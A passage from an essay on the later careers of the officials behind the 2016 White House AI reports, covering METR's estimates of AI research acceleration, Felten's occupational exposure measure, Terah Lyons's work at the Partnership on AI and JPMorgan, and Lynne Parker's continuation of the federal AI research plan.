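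But none of these figures measures how fast the models are improving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure this at Anthropic. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on clearly defined tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

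This is a better test than chess because the tool and the product are the same kind of thing. It also avoids some of the problems with scales, since METR compared Anthropic with its own past on a single index. The result goes against Felten's expectation, because the pace of improvement roughly doubled, whereas chess ratings rose steadily through three decades of exponentially growing inputs.

The effort it took to double the pace of AI progress is more in Felten's favour, because it shows steep diminishing returns, much as he predicted. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, estimated the necessary effort in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power for training. If only the algorithms speed up, they must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.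 Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and in Cotra's simple model that counts as much as their labour, so the labour required rises by the square of that figure, or between four and nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is about ten times the labour for twice the progress. Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about twelve times.

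Yet steep diminishing returns do not rule out an explosion. Suppose ten times the labour always doubles the pace of progress, and each equal step in AI's ability multiplies useful labour by ten. If the first step takes a year, the next takes six months, the one after that takes three, and all the steps together take no more than two years. Only some other limit, such as a shortage of chips, would stop it. If each step instead adds as much labour as the first step did, the pace rises more gently, from 1 to 2, 2.4 and then 2.7. Felten was right that the choice of scale matters, but the useful scale here is the amount of research a machine can do, which tournament results can't measure.

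People who have studied the new figures disagree about which case is closer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stressed that METR had seen no strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. The futurist Ramez Naam, today's nearest counterpart to Felten, calculated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop of self-improvement would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Forecasts built on benchmarks implied that by September AI could do tasks of 26.7 hours with 80% reliability, but in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) Naam estimated from OpenAI's internal records that the real figure inside the company was about 12 minutes.

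Felten made the modest claim that an intelligence explosion is not "unquestionable" and that anyone predicting one has to explain why returns won't shrink too fast. That claim has held up, but his alternative view, that progress stays close to linear, now looks doubtful for AI research.

### Measuring which jobs AI touches

Felten's other work on AI is about jobs. With two management scholars, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans, he built a measure called AI Occupational Exposure, which they published in full in 2021. They chose the word "exposure" to be neutral. A high score means that AI overlaps with the abilities a job uses, whether AI replaces the worker or helps them.

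Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, set out the method again and adapted it to language models. They start with ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 human abilities, such as oral comprehension and arm-hand steadiness. Survey respondents recruited online rated how closely each application relates to each ability. Adding up an ability's ten ratings gives its AI score, *A*. A US Department of Labor database then supplies two weights for every ability in more than 800 occupations: the level of the ability that the job calls for (*L*, which the 2023 paper calls prevalence) and its importance to the job (*I*). The exposure of an occupation is the weighted average of the scores:

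**Exposure = sum of (A × L × I) ÷ sum of (L × I)**

Here is a small example with two abilities and invented numbers:

| | AI score (A) | History lecturer (L × I) | Roofer (L × I) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written comprehension | 1.0 | 5 × 5 = 25 | 2 × 2 = 4 |
| Arm-hand steadiness | 0.2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| **Exposure** | | 25.2 ÷ 26 = **0.97** | 8 ÷ 24 = **0.33** |

The roofer does some reading, but the job depends far more on steady hands, which pulls the average down.

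For the 2023 version, the three researchers set the weight of every application except language modelling to zero. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries had led the original ranking, but telemarketers came first in the new one, followed by university and college teachers of English, foreign languages, history and law. University and college teachers took 14 of the top 20 places. The change is smaller than it looks, because the old and new scores have a correlation of 0.979 across all occupations.

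Better-paid occupations also tended to have higher exposure, whereas the December report had predicted that automation would mainly hurt low-paid workers. Both can be true, since a well-paid worker may be exposed to a tool that makes her more productive. Felten and his co-authors use the example of telemarketers to show that the score doesn't distinguish between software that helps workers and software that replaces them. Software could suggest replies during a call, or it could make the call itself.

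Later studies have tested how well such scores predict employment. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and colleagues, applied Felten's measure and two others to American job advertisements up to 2018. Workplaces with more exposed work advertised more AI jobs and hired less for other jobs, but the economists could not detect an effect across whole occupations or industries. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used newer exposure measures to study payroll records from after the release of ChatGPT. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, while older workers in the same occupations saw no such decline. Felten's formula gives a junior and a senior accountant the same score, so it can't capture this difference by age, which was the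 most important one in the study.

### Offchain Labs and the oversight board

In 2018 Felten co-founded Offchain Labs, which develops Arbitrum, a system that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain faster and cheaper. The same year he joined the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a small federal body that checks whether counterterrorism programmes, including electronic surveillance, respect people's privacy and rights.

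In January 2025 President Trump removed Felten and the two other members whom Democrats had chosen. That left the board with one member, too few to conduct most of its business. Felten and Travis LeBlanc, another of the three, sued. On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled the removals unlawful. The law governing the board doesn't say when a president may dismiss a member, but Walton reasoned that members could hardly oversee the executive branch if the president could fire them at will. The government appealed, and the appeals court stayed the ruling.

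Felten could keep his victory only if the courts accepted that Congress had meant to protect the board's members and that the Constitution allowed it to. The Supreme Court took up the constitutional question in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a case about the president's dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member. Felten had once been the commission's chief technologist.

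## Terah Lyons and the staff who stayed in AI policy

Lyons was the most junior of the four best-known officials, and the only one who went on to make AI policy her main job. According to the biography in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (2018), her White House work also included overseeing robotics policy, advising on automated vehicles and leading the effort to fit civil and commercial drones into American airspace. She therefore already knew drones well when the AI subcommittee, which she served as executive secretary, chose them to show how regulators should treat AI.

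Lyons's biographies differ on how large a role she had in the initiative. The 2018 one says she "helped establish and direct" it, while a later speaker's profile, MIT Technology Review's *Terah Lyons*, says she directed the US government's first national AI strategy. The earlier wording fits the record better, since Felten co-chaired the subcommittee and Holdren and Smith signed its report. Lyons recalled in a 2018 podcast by the accounting firm EY that Obama took a personal interest in the AI work, and his long conversation with Joi Ito supports her account.

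Lyons left government in March 2017. That month she discussed the December report's call for "aggressive policy action" to help displaced workers. Nextgov's *This is the Job-Killer the Trump Team Should Worry About* (2017) reported that she thought it was not yet clear whether Trump's White House would act on it. She then became a technology policy fellow at the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser.

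In October 2017 the Partnership on AI (PAI), a nonprofit that large technology companies had set up a year earlier, hired Lyons as its first executive director. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* quotes at length from an essay she published that week. She wrote that people already relied on algorithms for medical diagnoses, car insurance prices and criminal risk scores, but that the ability to measure the consequences was "still immature".

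### How the Partnership on AI worked

Researchers from Amazon, Facebook, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft announced PAI on 28 September 2016, two weeks before the White House published the October report. Apple joined later, but PAI counts it as a founder. The companies pledged an undisclosed sum over several years. In Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*, co-chair Eric Horvitz of Microsoft promised a "fiercely independent" organisation.

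PAI tried to secure that independence through its board and its funding rules. According to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*, the bylaws require equal numbers of directors from companies and nonprofits. Six nonprofit directors joined the six from the founding companies, with Google and DeepMind taking turns in one seat. By 2018 the board included people from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the MacArthur Foundation and OpenAI, which was then a nonprofit. Member companies contribute yearly, and foundations such as Ford and MacArthur have also given money. PAI treats the main corporate funding as general support, so that a company cannot pay for a particular study.

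Directors approve the research strategy but have no say in what a project concludes. That rule keeps Amazon, for instance, from blocking an unwelcome finding about its products. It does less to stop PAI from avoiding the subject, because the founding companies hold half the votes on strategy.

When Lyons arrived, 21 new partners were joining the existing 32. Partnership on AI listed Amnesty International, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Felten's old centre at Princeton among them. The practical work went on in working groups on jobs, safety and fairness, each with one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit.

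Nothing they produced was binding. PAI is a private charity with no legal powers, and its members sign up to tenets in which they promise to "seek", "strive" and "work to" do various things. One tenet commits them to opposing AI that would violate human rights, but it doesn't specify who decides when a member has broken it. Lyons's previous office could also only give advice, but the federal agencies it advised answered to the same president, unlike the companies PAI advised.

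### What she told Congress

On 18 April 2018 Lyons testified before a House subcommittee on information technology, at the third in a series of hearings on AI. She spoke for PAI, so her statement is better evidence of what its more than 50 member organisations could accept than of what she herself wanted.

Lyons argued that a gap between the people who develop AI and those who live with the results would both limit progress and cause harm. She said companies therefore needed to hear early from civil liberties groups, academics and the industries they were about to change. Taking part is usually unpaid, which is easier for a large company than for a small charity, so PAI was developing a programme to support civil society groups that wanted to take part.

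Lyons described PAI as a body that could recommend good practice, pay for independent studies, explain the likely course of AI research to the public and provide expertise to lawmakers. She asked Congress only to support similarly broad discussions, and invited members to tell PAI where to direct its attention. She proposed no law, budget or regulator, and did not press Congress to carry out the 2016 recommendations, such as putting senior technical experts into agencies.

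Part of the reason is that PAI had said from the start it would not lobby. An organisation whose members include both Amazon and the ACLU would also have struggled to agree on a bill. The testimony makes a good case for consultation but does not explain what should happen when a company has listened to its critics and still disagrees, a problem that became PAI's main difficulty.

### Risk scores in the courts

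PAI's most substantial work under Lyons was on risk-assessment tools, the kind of software that ProPublica had investigated in 2016. These statistical models use facts such as age and criminal record to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. California had passed a law that would require courts to use them in deciding whom to hold before trial. PAI published its study of the tools in April 2019, and VentureBeat described it as one of PAI's first public and declarative actions.

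Staff at the Partnership on AI wrote its *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* with suggestions or text from 30 to 40 member organisations. The report starts by distinguishing accuracy from validity. A tool is accurate if its predictions match the data that its makers held back for testing. It is valid only if those data reflect the world and the tool answers the right question. If people in two neighbourhoods commit crimes at the same rate, but police patrol one more heavily and make twice as many arrests there, a model trained on arrest records will rate the heavily patrolled neighbourhood's residents as twice as risky. The next year's arrests will then appear to confirm its predictions.

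Another objection would remain even with perfect data. The model learns from other people's behaviour and applies the pattern to the person in court. In *Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a sentencing case, the court noted that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision would get a medium or high score for violence even if they had never committed a violent offence.

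Supporters of the tools usually compare them with judges, who have biases of their own, or with cash bail. PAI's experts widely preferred the harder test of whether a tool beats other reforms with the same aim. A tool might improve on cash bail and still be a worse use of money than, for example, reminding defendants when to come to court.

PAI set out ten requirements for the tools, including that outside researchers be able to examine the data and that each score come with a measure of its uncertainty. It found that existing tools largely failed to meet these requirements, and said policymakers should avoid using them in decisions to detain people until they did. PAI was more open to using the tools to release people automatically, since a mistake there does not put anyone in jail.

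This was an advance on the October report's call for "extra care". An overwhelming majority of the experts thought the tools unfit for detention decisions at that point, but *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* says the group Eckersley helped convene reached no consensus on whether the tools could ever be appropriate.

That gap let people with opposite aims welcome the result. An analyst at Upturn, a group critical of the tools, said in the Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards* (2019) that no American jurisdiction he knew of came close to meeting the ten requirements. Four days later Arnold Ventures, a leading backer of the tools, also agreed with PAI's principles in its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019), but continued to argue for well-tested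 risk scores. Officials could also ignore the advice. In 2020 the federal Bureau of Prisons used an algorithm to help choose which prisoners to release early during the pandemic, a use that PAI also opposed.

### Baidu and Access Now

Baidu, the Chinese search company, joined in October 2018 as PAI's first member from China. Lyons said that any conversation about the future of AI without China was "an incomplete conversation", and Partnership on AI (2018) promised to add more Chinese members. But Baidu left in 2020, citing the cost, and PAI again had no Chinese presence, according to *Baidu Leaves Partnership on AI*, which summarises a *Wired* report. A company with its own self-driving-car programme could presumably have paid the fee, so Baidu most likely no longer thought membership worth the money. By Lyons's own standard this was a failure, but the attempt was worth making because American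 and Chinese companies had few other places to discuss AI safety.

The departure of Access Now, an international digital rights group, raised harder questions because PAI had worked to include civil society. When Access Now joined about a year earlier, it warned that ethical principles were only a first step and needed binding safeguards. In October 2020 it published its resignation letter. It had not found that PAI changed member companies' attitudes or got them to consult civil society systematically, and it saw the role of groups like itself shrinking. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that allows mass surveillance, and concluded that PAI would never support one.

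PAI had published an educational guide to facial recognition without taking a position on its use. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which were among the best-known sellers of the technology, and the ACLU, Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported campaigns to ban it. Lyons told VentureBeat (2020) that PAI decided case by case where it could do the most good, and was not always in the best position to take a stance. To the broader complaint, she replied that changing an industry takes time and that PAI's programmes were only two years old. She said she could already see companies making "incremental choices" because of their involvement. Her examples included Facebook and Microsoft's role in a contest to detect deepfakes, but she declined to name the companies concerned when discussing fairness.

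Her request for patience was reasonable for such a young organisation. But nobody outside PAI can check an improvement at an unnamed company, so her answer did little to rebut Access Now, which had been a member for a year and had seen no such change. Amazon and Microsoft did suspend facial recognition sales to American police in June 2020, but they did so during huge street protests, which suggests that public pressure influenced them more than two years of working groups had.

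PAI may have been more willing to criticize courts than its own funders' products. The difference could also be because its experts nearly all agreed about detention, while its members were deeply split over facial recognition. In either case, Access Now found that the nonprofits' half of the board's votes gave them no control over the companies.

Lyons announced on 16 December 2020, in *A Joint Statement from Terah Lyons & PAI Board Chair* (Lyons and Horvitz, 2020), that she would step down on 31 January 2021 to take up a new opportunity and make time for personal commitments. Neither she nor Horvitz, by then the board's chair, mentioned the resignations. Horvitz praised PAI's research on risk scores, its work on documenting machine-learning systems and its new database of AI incidents, a public record of failures that developers could learn from. This is useful work for an advisory body,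 and a fairer measure of her tenure than whether she reformed Facebook.

### JPMorgan Chase

Lyons then advised start-ups at the investment firm Zetta Venture Partners and worked on AI and geopolitics for the consultancy Albright Stonebridge Group. She also helped steer Stanford's AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, and advised a federal body on how agencies use AI. In January 2024 she joined the bank JPMorgan Chase as head of AI policy. As of 2026, the bank's *Our Team* lists her as Managing Director and Global Head of Artificial Intelligence & Data Policy.

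She set out the bank's position in a late 2025 interview for *The Forum File*, the newsletter of the Financial Services Forum, a trade group for large banks. JPMorgan wanted clear guardrails, respect for existing rules and a "pro-innovation" policy that lets private companies develop the technology, and it wanted to avoid fragmented rules. More than 200,000 employees had access to the bank's own suite of language-model tools, and the bank estimated that half of its staff actively used such tools. For high-risk decisions such as granting credit, it relied on tightly constrained models and could trace their every action.

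Much of this could have come from the October report, which also favored adapting existing rules. Banks can easily hold this position because regulators already examine them closely. The larger change is in who does the checking. At PAI, Lyons oversaw a study that concluded outside researchers must be able to inspect a tool that affects people's liberty. At JPMorgan, she described a rigorous internal review. Being denied a loan is less serious than being jailed, and she now speaks for an employer, so the interview does not show that she has changed her mind. But an applicant rejected because of the bank's model has much the same interest in an independent check as a defendant does.

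### Michael Garris and Afua Bruce

Garris, who co-chaired the AI subcommittee with Felten, was a career scientist at NIST, so his job did not depend on who was president. NIST has since taken on much more of the testing and standards work he listed for the subcommittee. In January 2023 it published a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, which gives organisations a method for finding and measuring problems in their systems.

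Bruce ran the staff of the whole NSTC as its executive director, and AI was one of many subjects. She later worked on technology in the public interest at the think tank New America and at DataKind, which supplies data scientists to charities. She and Amy Sample Ward wrote *The Tech That Comes Next* (2022), a book on how technologists, funders and communities can build fairer technology together.

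### Lynne Parker and the survival of the research plan

Parker, a robotics researcher from the University of Tennessee, did more than anyone else in the group to carry the 2016 work into later administrations. She had co-chaired the task force behind the research plan while at the National Science Foundation. In 2018 she joined OSTP under Trump to work on AI, and in February 2019 Trump signed an executive order creating the American AI Initiative. That April, in *On the Front Lines of the White House AI Initiative*, an interview for the supercomputing conference SC19, she described her job as developing policies to speed up AI to promote economic growth, quality of life and "national economic security".

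The government updated the research plan in June 2019. It kept all seven of the 2016 strategies, including the one on the safety and security of AI systems, and added an eighth on partnerships with companies and universities. Congress then put federal coordination of AI research into law, and in January 2021 Parker became the first director of a White House office to manage it. She stayed on under Biden until 2022. His administration's 2023 update kept the eight strategies and added a ninth on international cooperation. In 2025, during Trump's second term, Parker returned to OSTP as its principal deputy director.

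The December report fared much worse. Trump's 2019 order included training for workers, but nothing like the wage insurance, stronger unemployment benefits and tax changes that Furman's team had proposed, so Lyons's doubts of March 2017 were justified. Those measures would have been expensive and divided the parties. Both parties could support a list of research priorities, partly because it left each agency to set its own programme and budget. For the same reason, the list's survival did less for safety research, which remained a priority under three presidents without guaranteed funding.
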